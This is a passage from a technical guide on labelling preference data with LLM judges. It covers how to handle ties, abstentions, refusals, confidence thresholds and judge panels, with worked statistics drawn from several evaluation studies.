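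A strong position bias also creates false ties if a reversed verdict counts as a tie when the answers are swapped. With the bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 (β = −2.35), the better answer in a pair with a clear winner (θ = 1.5) wins only 15% of the time when it comes first but almost always when it comes second, so this rule would call a tie on about 85% of such pairs. The rule would also miss half the real ties if the judge's verdicts on them were random. A dataset should therefore record "the judge declared a tie" and "the verdict reversed" as different outcomes.

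*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) separates declared ties from verdicts that reverse when the two solutions are swapped. Its judges pick the best of several solutions to a problem and may reply "no preference", because two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong and a forced choice would add noise. If the verdict reverses, the method picks a winner at random. That is reasonable in a tournament, where one solution has to advance, but in a preference dataset the random choice would become a permanent label.

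### How the chance of a tie depends on the quality gap

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena has counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, but *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) recommends a model that includes ties directly. Statisticians published two such models decades ago. Both start from the quality gap d = s_A − s_B.

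Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences. The judge declares a tie unless the difference it perceives is larger than a threshold t:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − t))
P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + t))
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson (1970) kept the Bradley-Terry odds between A and B, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. A parameter ν sets how common ties are:

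P(A wins) / P(B wins) = e^d
P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good answers tie half the time, which means t = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in the first model and ν = 1 in the second. The table uses these values, and its last two columns show how often the judge is right when it names a winner.

| Gap d | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Winner is right, Rao-Kupper | Winner is right, Davidson |
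|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | No better answer | No better answer |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 54% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% | 81% | 73% |
| 3 | 11% | 30% | 98% | 95% |

In both models, ties are most common when the gap is zero and become rarer as it grows. But at a gap of 0.1, the judge still names a winner half the time, and those verdicts are almost as unreliable as they were without a tie option. With these settings, allowing ties only halves the number of near-random labels.

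Davidson's model with ν = 1 also describes the swap rule for a judge with no position bias. Suppose the judge makes two independent forced choices and picks A each time with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/2)). Then A wins both with probability p², B wins both with probability (1 − p)², and the two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). These are the three probabilities in Davidson's model.

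Real ties don't follow either model closely. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena and got errors of more than 10% on the ties. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors by a factor of about 100. So people's readiness to call a tie depends on more than the gap, and a developer can't assume one threshold for a whole dataset.

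### Judges that never use the option

Adding "tie" to the list of replies may change nothing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open-weight judges using a new dataset of 1,000 summaries. For most of the experiments, one model wrote two versions of a summary with the same content in different words. The judges weren't told who had written them, so a tie was the right verdict. All three prompts allowed "Tie" as a reply.

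| What the prompt asked for | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Decide which summary is better, and explain briefly | About 0% |
| Assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decide | 71% to 84% |
| Write notes with quotations, score each summary from the notes alone, then decide | 82% to 94% |

The first prompt probably failed because its question was which summary was better, and it mentioned ties only in the output format. With that wording, no judge split its verdicts between the two summaries more unevenly than 55 to 45. In aggregate, the verdicts looked random, even though the judges could have declared ties instead.

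When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, verdicts shifted towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points under the prompt that listed criteria, 4 to 11 points under the simplest prompt, and at most 2 points under the prompt with notes. A judge that correctly declares a tie between plain paraphrases may therefore still pick a winner when one answer looks more thorough.

These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran at temperature zero, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The tie rates also don't show how the judges handle pairs with a real difference. In the last prompt, the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 5, so two summaries of somewhat different quality could easily get the same total.

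### Judges that use it too often

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tests for both errors with TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark about citations. In some of its pairs, the two answers have the same content, but one adds source titles and citation markers to sentences they share. A judge should call these pairs ties, and its prompt allows this.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 83.5% of the time on financial ones. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. GPT-5.5 rejected answers that added only padding 99.5% of the time, so length doesn't explain its preference. It picked answers with source titles but not the rest of the citation display 58.8% of the time.

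The researchers then tried stricter prompts. The strictest removed the preference, and all three judges called a tie on every pair with equal content. An auditor who tested only such pairs would have concluded that the problem was solved.

But the benchmark also has 100 pairs with a moderate gap. In each pair, both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step. One question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers name Coahuila in Mexico, but only the plain one explains how the Mascogos, the group in its source, are connected to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The table shows how often each judge did.

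| Judge | Pick the better answer | Ignore citation formatting | Correctness first, then support | Tie if both conclusions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

Almost all the remaining verdicts were ties. The prompt in the last column told the judges to call a tie even if one answer had better supporting detail, so GPT-5.5 was mostly following instructions. The results for the third prompt are more worrying. It told the judges to use completeness of support as a tiebreaker, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 still called a tie 28.5% of the time and Gemma 57%.

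A test with obvious mistakes wouldn't have revealed this, because the three commercial judges still picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong.

A tie can mean three things in this benchmark. On pairs with equal content, a tie is correct. On another 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific, and at least one annotator called a tie on 96 of them, so a tie from the judge reflects reasonable uncertainty. On pairs where people agree that one answer is better, a tie means the judge has missed a real difference. With the third prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie on 42 of the moderate pairs, but people had called a tie on only 5 of those 42 (12%), barely more than their 9% rate across all moderate pairs.

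### The two-step remedy

The researchers recovered the lost verdicts by splitting the judge's work into two calls. In the first, the judge converts each answer into a record with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records omit source titles and citation markers. In the second call, the judge compares the two records, seeing only them and the question.

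With this method, the judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate pairs. Two-step judging also gave ties on every pair with equal content. An earlier version that kept only correctness information could lose the moderate differences, so the choice of fields matters.

The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. For a dataset the size of Constitutional AI's, that would be roughly $3,400 to $3,900. It is also unclear which step is responsible for the method's results, because the first call lists missing support and so may already determine which answer is worse.

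TraceJudgeBench contains no comparisons of harmfulness. To compare two phishing guides, a developer might record each guide's usable steps, likely damage and any obstacles left to the user, but not its apologies or tone. These fields would have to match the developer's definition of harm and be tested on harmful answers before anyone relied on the result.

### How often people declare ties

Human votes give a rough idea of how common ties should be. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive (non-tie) votes. For closely matched pairs, where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. In the news summaries that Zhang and colleagues used, people's ratings of two summaries were equal 14.7% of the time, with similar rates for experts (15.9%) and crowdworkers (13.9%).

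GPT-5 called a tie on 3.9% of pairs in Landesberg's experiment, which looks low next to these human rates. But the right rate depends on the pairs, so the human rates aren't a target for other datasets. Two answers from the same model to a harmful prompt could easily tie more often than answers from two different chatbots to ordinary questions.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in its three datasets were draws. The largest dataset had 106,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The difference from Lee's figure could come from which votes were chosen or from whether "both bad" counts as a tie.

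Tang and colleagues also dispute that a draw means the two models are equally good. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the models' ratings had almost no effect on how often draws occurred, though they were slightly rarer when the ratings were furthest apart. When they stopped updating the ratings after a draw, their predictions of later votes improved by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system.

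This seems to conflict with Lee, who found a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and how far its votes were from an even split. But both findings could be correct for the measure each used. Lee included only pairs of models with many votes and calculated the gap between the two models from those votes, while Tang and colleagues included every vote and calculated the gap from overall ratings.

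The dispute matters less for preference labels than for leaderboards. If a strong and a weak model both answer an easy question correctly, a draw accurately describes their answers, even though it misleadingly suggests that the models are equally strong. Similarly, one model may be much safer than another overall, but if both comply with a particular harmful request in equally harmful ways, a tie is the right label for that pair.

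### The case for forcing a choice

Supporters of forced choice can argue that a judge allowed to declare a tie can skip the careful reading needed to find a small difference. On the moderate pairs in TraceJudgeBench, some judges did miss differences they were able to detect, since the same judges found nearly all of them with the plain prompt.

Allowing ties can also discard weak evidence that is useful in a large dataset. For example, GPT-5's verdicts on Landesberg's pairs with small gaps were right 66.3% of the time.

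How much information is lost by allowing ties depends on which pairs the judge calls ties. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a label that is right with probability r carries 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) bits of information about which is better. A label with 66.3% accuracy carries 0.078 bits and one with 52.5% accuracy carries 0.0018 bits, so replacing the second with a tie loses about one-fortieth as much information as replacing the first.

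Allowing ties is easier to reverse than forcing a choice, because the developer can return to the tied pairs and ask the judge which answer it would pick if it had to. Forced labels alone don't reveal how many of them were ties, as an earlier section showed, and the judge's stylistic preferences can add a consistent error to them.

A developer can record both ties and forced choices by first letting the judge answer A, B or tie, then making it choose between A and B on the tied pairs. The dataset stores both replies, so a later user can drop the forced labels or give them less weight. This takes one extra call per tie and keeps any weak signal in the forced labels without presenting it as a firm preference.

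### Testing a tie option with planted pairs

Before relying on ties, a developer should include pairs with known relationships among those the judge compares. Identical answers are a useful first check, but they are too easy to be the only one. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always tied on identical answers, although they often reversed their verdicts on similar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash also tied on every identical pair in TraceJudgeBench, but they chose the cited answer in about half the pairs with equal content.

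A better test uses four kinds of planted pair, each shown in both orders:

| Planted pair | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer twice | Tie | The judge ignores the tie option or follows position |
| An answer and a paraphrase | Tie | Wording decides close calls |
| An answer and a copy with an apology or a politer tone | Tie | A surface feature decides close calls |
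| Two answers with a moderate gap in harm | The less harmful answer | A tie means that the judge is losing real differences |

The answers should come from the dataset under test, including pairs in which both are unsafe. To create a moderate gap in harm, the developer can delete one important step from a harmful answer, which avoids writing any new harmful text. At least two people should then check that the shorter version is less harmful, because any user might be able to fill in the missing step.

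The results often involve a trade-off. With the prompt to ignore citation formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie on 93% of the pairs with only a slight difference and 9% of the moderate ones. With the prompt that put correctness first, the rates were 98.5% and 28.5%. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 near-equal pairs and 7,000 with moderate gaps, and the judge behaves the same way on them:

| Prompt | Near-equal pairs that still get a label | Moderate pairs with a correct label |
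|---|---|---|
| Ignore citation formatting | 210 | 6,370 |
| Correctness first, then support | 45 | 5,005 |

The stricter prompt removes 165 more near-random labels than the first prompt but loses 1,365 correct ones. Forced choice would have kept all 3,000 near-random labels, so the first prompt is a large improvement over forced choice, and the stricter prompt adds little. GPT-5.5 showed almost no such trade-off. With the stricter prompt, it declared a tie on 99% of the slight differences and only 1% of the moderate ones.

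The developer needs to repeat the test after changing the judge or the prompt. Given a faithful rewording of the stricter prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better answer 91% of the time on 50 financial pairs with moderate gaps, and never called a tie. When the researchers added a requirement to call a tie whenever the final answers matched, it called a tie every time.

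## Letting the judge abstain when its confidence is low

A tie is a judgment that neither answer is better. An abstention means the judge's confidence is too low to name a winner, although one answer may be clearly worse. A refusal gives no information about the answers' relative quality or the judge's confidence, because the judge has declined to handle the content at all. If a dataset stores all three as a missing label, nobody can tell later which pairs are nearly equal, which need a better judge, and which need a judge that won't refuse them.

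### Why refusals need their own code

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built 100,788 preference records for models that read images as well as text. GPT-4V judged each pair in both orders, and they kept a preference only if the two verdicts agreed. They discarded pairs that GPT-4V called ties. When GPT-4V refused because the question, image or answers were harmful, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision choose instead.

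Using a second judge kept harmful material that would otherwise have been dropped from the dataset. But each record holds only the question, the image, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, so it doesn't show which judge made the choice. Labels on the most harmful pairs may therefore follow a different standard from the rest. Gemini had also written some of the answers, and Zhang and colleagues describe the order swap only for GPT-4V. An auditor could check for these problems if each record named the judge and noted the refusal.

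Refusals can also go unnoticed. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) found that their judge refused to score two of the six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, regardless of the answer being scored. The judge's interface returned each refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the items dropped out of the average, and the researchers had to correct eight earlier reports. In a pilot for *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe native-language prompts failed or were blocked.

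A refusal can be recorded as a label if the developer reads only the probabilities of the letters A and B. Suppose the judge gives 2% to A, 1% to B and 97% to other ways of starting its response, such as an apology. Rescaling the two letters to add up to 100% gives A a probability of 67%, which looks like a mild preference. The developer should store the total probability of the two letters before rescaling and treat a very low total as a possible refusal.

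| Outcome to record | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | The judge considers neither answer better | Create no preference label |
| Abstention | The judge's confidence is below the threshold | Ask a stronger judge or a person |
| Refusal | The judge won't compare the answers | Use a judge that accepts the material, or a trained person |
| Failed call | No usable reply arrived | Try again |

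### Where the confidence comes from

A developer can estimate the judge's confidence by asking it for a number, reading the probability of the letter it picks, or repeating the question and counting how often the verdict recurs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proposed another method, called simulated annotators. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences before it compares the new pair, repeat this with four other people's preferences, and average the five probabilities. If the examples lead to different verdicts, the average moves towards 50%.

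For abstention, confidence needs to be higher on correct verdicts than on wrong ones. A standard measure of this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Badshah and colleagues compared several sources of confidence, with these results for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench:

| Source of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
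| Number stated by the judge | 0.450 |
| Agreement over five repeated samples | 0.464 |
| Agreement among five simulated annotators | 0.600 |
| Agreement between the two answer orders | 0.679 |
| Probability of the chosen letter, one order | 0.704 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.777 |

Five votes give only a coarse measure of confidence, with three possible levels (3, 4 or 5 votes for the winner). But the majority of five samples was right more often than the averaged probabilities, 83.7% against 76.6%. So the method that gives the most accurate verdicts may not be the best one for identifying doubtful verdicts.

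Jung and colleagues got a better result for simulated annotators. With GPT-4-turbo on a set of chat answers, their method scored 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the probability of the chosen letter. The results may differ because Badshah and colleagues counted the simulated annotators' votes, while Jung and colleagues averaged their probabilities. It is also unclear how much imitating real people matters. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the method still scored 0.705, so most of the gain on this dataset came from varying the examples.

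A judge's stated confidence can match its average accuracy and still be useless for abstention. If a judge claims 80% confidence in every verdict and is right 80% of the time, its confidence doesn't help decide which verdicts to withhold. Qwen2.5-14B had a similar problem on Chatbot Arena. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for averaged probabilities. But stated confidence was worse at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.476 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.744 for averaged probabilities.

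Probabilities are least useful when a surface feature misleads the judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on a benchmark where the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. The probability margin between the two options scored 0.431 as a signal for abstention, which is below chance, so the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A small classifier that read the judges' internal activations scored 0.39 higher but needed human labels for training. It may also help less with safety data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reading the activations raised average accuracy to only 64.7%, from 60.8% for verdicts averaged over both answer orders.

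### How written reasoning hides uncertainty

Many developers ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. The probability of each verdict then depends on the explanation. Once the judge has written that answer B is less harmful, it will almost certainly choose B, even if it could easily have argued for A.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how reasoning affects a judge's certainty. They placed the possible verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over them. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it on RewardBench, a collection of preference tests, and from 0.114 to 0.012 on MT-Bench. A judge split 60/40 between two options would have a standard deviation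 of 0.49, so GPT-4o was close to certain on most pairs even without reasoning.

If r is one possible explanation, the judge's overall probability of choosing A is

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

where the sum runs over all the explanations it might write. Reading the letter's probability after one explanation gives only P(A | r). If 60% of the possible explanations end in favour of A, and each leads to its verdict with 99% probability, a single run will look almost certain although the judge is close to undecided. The developer can estimate P(A) by sampling many explanations and counting the verdicts, or can ask for the letter without any reasoning.

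Dropping the reasoning can make the verdicts less accurate. On RewardBench, accuracy without reasoning fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, though it rose from 88.6% to 90.5% for GPT-4o. A developer could get the verdict from a call with reasoning and the confidence from a separate call without it, if that confidence predicts errors in the verdicts made with reasoning.

### How SCOPE sets a threshold

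SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses human labels to decide how confident a judge must be. It asks for the letter without reasoning and averages the probability of A over the two orders. If A gets 0.90 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the average p̄ is 0.65 and the judge's verdict is A. SCOPE then calculates the entropy of this average, a measure of uncertainty:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

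The entropy is 0.65 in this example, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. An average of 0.95 would give an entropy of 0.20. Since entropy rises steadily as p̄ approaches 0.5, setting a maximum entropy is equivalent to setting a minimum confidence.

Strong position bias can make SCOPE abstain even when one answer is clearly better. With the bias estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, the better answer's chances of winning in the earlier example average to about 58% over the two orders, which looks like low confidence. Averaging the log-odds instead would give a 95% preference, if the bias really is constant. Storing both probabilities also makes it possible to distinguish a pair with 0.99 and 0.01 from a pair with 0.50 in both orders, since both average to 0.50.

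To choose the threshold, the developer takes a calibration set of pairs with human labels and counts how many verdicts each possible threshold would accept and how many of those are wrong. For a target error rate α, a threshold passes if

errors ≤ α × accepted pairs − 1

With a target error rate of 10%, 200 accepted pairs may contain at most 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 19 errors. Twenty errors would be exactly 10% but would leave no margin for an error on a new pair. The rule is stricter for small samples, allowing only 4 errors among 50 accepted pairs, and a threshold that accepts fewer than 10 pairs cannot pass.

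A looser threshold can pass after a stricter one has failed. For example, 27 errors among 250 accepted pairs are too many, but if the next 50 pairs add only 2 errors, 29 among 300 is acceptable. SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that passes, and withholds every verdict if none passes.

### How many verdicts remain

Badshah and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, used half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows results for two of their four main judges at a target error of 10%.

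| Judge and benchmark | Accuracy on all pairs | Coverage | Error among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 73.8% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 80.7% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 76.6% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-Bench | 76.7% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 88.0% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 81.0% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

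Small changes in the target greatly affect coverage. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B kept 79.0% of its verdicts at a target of 15% but only 7.2% at 5%. Accepting every verdict with at least 90% confidence, without calibration, gave error rates of 18% to 25% on this benchmark.

SCOPE controls the average error over many possible calibration sets, so the error for a particular set can be higher. With Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge pairs, the error on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% over the splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%.

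*Trust or Escalate* gives a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the calibration set will produce a threshold that meets the target. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence limit for the error rate exceeds the target. At 90% confidence, their rule allows at most 14 errors among 200 accepted pairs, while SCOPE allows 19. Their system starts with a cheap judge and passes uncertain pairs to stronger ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, it covered 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4-turbo with a threshold based only on the observed error rate covered 57.7% of pairs but met the target in 47.5% of runs.

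Badshah and colleagues report that *Trust or Escalate* covered 17% to 23% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 25% to 54% for SCOPE. Part of the difference comes from *Trust or Escalate*'s stronger guarantee. They also gave it the coarse vote counts instead of the averaged probabilities.

A guarantee of "10% risk" can allow more than 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines several judges, either by averaging their scores or by letting each one vote or abstain. When the judges are different models, the paper's best method gives each its own threshold and then adjusts all the thresholds together. The paper defines risk as wrong verdicts divided by all pairs, including those on which the system abstains. On one set of social conversations, three differently prompted copies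 of the same judge gave verdicts on 49.5% of pairs at a risk of 9.7%, so about 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong (0.097 / 0.495). Someone building preference data needs the error rate among accepted verdicts, because only those become labels.

### What the guarantee leaves out

SCOPE's guarantee has a gap even on ordinary pairs. Its proof treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs even after the threshold has been chosen using them. Suppose a judge guesses on every pair and its confidence is meaningless. About once in 1,000 calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right by chance and a threshold will pass. The verdicts it then accepts on new pairs will be wrong half the time, although the target was 10%. This judge would almost always abstain, so the damage is small.

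Angelopoulos (2026) explains in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that the standard guarantee assumes a stricter threshold never increases the quantity under control. The error rate among accepted verdicts can break this assumption, because it can rise when the judge withholds some correct verdicts. Angelopoulos adds an error term that depends on how far the threshold moves when one calibration pair is removed. The term should be small if confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones reasonably well, which is consistent with the 9.7% to 9.9% error rates in the SCOPE tests. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) find in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that the possible excess shrinks with the square root of the calibration set's size, so halving the excess takes four times as many pairs.

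How a study treats ties matters more for near-equal pairs. Before drawing their samples, Badshah and colleagues removed every pair that people had called a tie. Cheng and colleagues also excluded human ties. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to choosing among many answers, but it assumes that people always have one favourite. None of these guarantees directly limits how often a judge names a winner when no answer is better.

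Suppose a dataset has 7,000 pairs with a better answer and 3,000 ties. The judge gives a verdict on 60% of the first group, and 10% of those verdicts are wrong. It also gives a verdict on 20% of the ties. The first group then yields 4,200 labels, 420 of them wrong, and the ties yield 600. The guarantee holds for the 4,200, but 1,020 of the 4,800 labels (21%) are wrong or meaningless. The share could be higher if the judge firmly prefers a surface feature such as an apology, because it would then be confident on many of the ties.

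The guarantee also assumes that new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench and tested it on the harder Chatbot Arena, the model accepted 97.7% of its verdicts, and 20.3% of those were wrong, twice the target. Calibrating on a harder benchmark and testing on RewardBench kept error rates below the target, at 3.5% to 6.7%, but led to more abstention than necessary.

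Moving from mixed pairs to both-unsafe pairs could easily cause the same failure. For example, if 200 accepted calibration pairs include 180 mixed pairs with 9 errors and 20 both-unsafe pairs with 10 errors, the overall error rate is 9.5%. This meets a 10% target even though the judge does no better than chance on the both-unsafe pairs. If half of the accepted pairs in a new dataset were both-unsafe and the judge's error rate on each kind stayed the same, its overall error rate would be 27.5%.

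### A calibration set for pairs of unsafe answers

To fix this, a developer should calibrate separately on pairs where both answers are unsafe. The pairs should be a random sample from the dataset that needs labels, so that they share its mix of prompts and answer models, and the judge should see the same instructions it will see when labeling that dataset. People should compare the answers for harm and be allowed to call a tie. If the developer counts it as an error whenever the judge picks a winner in a pair that people called a tie, the calibration inequality limits wrong and meaningless labels together.

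The human labels need to be more reliable than usual. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 2.2%. The method counted disagreements with the flipped labels as judge errors, so it abstained more often.

This could make calibration on harmful answers very expensive. If a single annotator is right only about 73% of the time, as the agreement rate in BeaverTails suggested, even a perfect judge would rarely pass at a 10% target. If annotators err independently, a majority vote of five would be right 87% of the time, and a majority vote of seven 91%. Annotators with clearer instructions might need fewer votes. Where annotators remain split, the developer should check whether they see a tie or firmly prefer opposite answers, because more votes won't settle a firm disagreement.

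The calibration set also needs to be large enough to contain a useful number of accepted pairs. On the benchmarks in the SCOPE tests, 200 calibration pairs gave most of the coverage that 1,000 did. But the smaller Qwen judge kept only about 14% of its verdicts on PKU-SafeRLHF. At that rate, 200 pairs would leave about 28 accepted pairs, and the rule would allow only one error among them. A set of 1,000 would leave about 140 and allow 13 errors.

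### Choosing a threshold for training data

Abstention is less of a problem in training than in some other uses. In a preference dataset, the developer can leave the pair out and lose only one record. But a system that has to show the user one of two answers must choose some other way if the judge abstains. Landesberg found that direct comparisons worked better than separate scores for this purpose, largely because they left fewer ties, even though some of the extra verdicts were wrong.

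The average error rate is a poor guide to which records to leave out, because it can hide a group of near-random labels among many good ones. It helps to look at accuracy within narrow bands of confidence. Here is an invented example with 600 calibration pairs, none of them ties:

| Judge's confidence | Pairs | Errors | Accuracy within the band | Error rate if all pairs down to this band are accepted |
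|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 200 | 12 | 94% | 6.0% |
| 80% to 90% | 100 | 17 | 83% | 9.7% |
| 70% to 80% | 100 | 32 | 68% | 15.3% |
| 50% to 70% | 200 | 94 | 53% | 25.8% |

A 10% error target accepts the top two bands but rejects the third, whose labels are right 68% of the time and could still be useful in a large dataset. A 16% target would include the third band, and a 26% target would accept everything, including 200 labels that are little better than chance. The developer should set the threshold where accuracy within a band falls close to 50%, or set it higher if good labels are plentiful, and then use the calibration rule to check the total error.

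Before accepting a weaker band, the developer should read its wrong verdicts, because confidence alone won't reveal a pattern in them. If most of the 32 wrong verdicts in the third band favour the politer answer, for example, a stricter threshold is safer, because those errors won't cancel out in training.

Abstention also changes the mix of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 1,800 mixed pairs and 3,500 both-unsafe pairs, and the judge keeps 90% of its verdicts on the mixed pairs but only 15% on the others. The share of mixed pairs rises from 34% to 76%. That may suit a developer who mainly wants the model to refuse harmful requests. But 525 both-unsafe pairs remain, and even a correct verdict on one of them marks a harmful answer as "chosen". Reporting coverage separately for each kind of pair shows how the mix has changed.

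## Using disagreement among several judges

A judge that favours polite answers can be confident about which of two equally harmful answers is better, so it won't abstain. Another judge may not share that preference, so a developer can have several judges (a judge panel) label the same pair independently and treat a split vote as a sign that the two answers may be nearly equal.

### Why a majority vote hides near-equal pairs

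Most panels store only the majority verdict, so a 2–1 vote for A is recorded the same way as a 3–0 vote for A. If an odd number of judges must each choose A or B, there is always a majority, even when every judge guesses. Storing the individual votes preserves how divided the judges were and requires no extra judging.

A stricter developer might keep only unanimous labels. If n judges guess independently, the probability that they all pick the same answer is 2 × (½)ⁿ. For three judges this is a quarter, because two of the eight equally likely vote patterns are unanimous (AAA and BBB). If three judges guessed on all 3,500 both-unsafe pairs in the running example, a majority vote would label every pair, and a unanimity rule would still keep about 875 labels.

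| Judges | Guessed pairs that pass | Number out of 3,500 | Clear pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 875 | 73% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 219 | 59% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 55 | 48% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 14 | 39% |

The last column assumes that each judge is right 90% of the time on clear pairs and that their errors are independent. A larger panel removes more guesses but also more good labels. Allowing one dissenting vote among five judges keeps 92% of the clear pairs but also 37.5% of the guesses.

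### Estimating the share of near-equal pairs

Two judges are enough for a rough estimate of how many pairs in a dataset are nearly equal. If f is that share, and all the other pairs have a clear winner, then

overall agreement = f × agreement on near-equal pairs + (1 − f) × agreement on clear pairs

Solving for f gives

f = (agreement on clear pairs − overall agreement) / (agreement on clear pairs − agreement on near-equal pairs)

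If the judges agree on 95% of clear pairs, 50% of near-equal pairs and 80% of all pairs, then one third of the pairs are near-equal, since f = (95 − 80)/(95 − 50) = 15/45.

The 50% figure assumes that the judges share no preferences when they guess. If both tend to pick the politer answer, they will agree more often. For example, two judges that each pick it 82% of the time agree on about 70% of near-equal pairs. The same overall agreement of 80% then gives f = 15/25, or 60%. One third is therefore close to a minimum, unless the judges have opposite preferences. The estimate also depends on how often the judges agree on clear pairs. If they agreed on 90% of them instead of 95%, the first calculation would give 25%.

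Real agreement rates also leave a wide range for f. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges and found that any two agreed on 76.7% of overall preferences on average when each judged an item once. Assuming 95% agreement on clear pairs, f would be 41% if the judges' guesses on near-equal pairs were independent and 73% if they agreed on 70% of those pairs. A developer can measure both kinds of agreement on planted pairs, but the planted near-equal pairs need to contain the same surface features as the real ones. Nobody has a full list of those features, so it is safer to report f as a range.

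Shared preferences also weaken the unanimity rule. In a panel of three, either all three judges agree or exactly two do. If two judges agree on an average share a of near-equal pairs, the panel is therefore unanimous on (3a − 1)/2 of those pairs. This is the 25% from before when a = 50%, but 55% when a = 70%. In the running example, 1,925 near-equal pairs would then pass instead of 875.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

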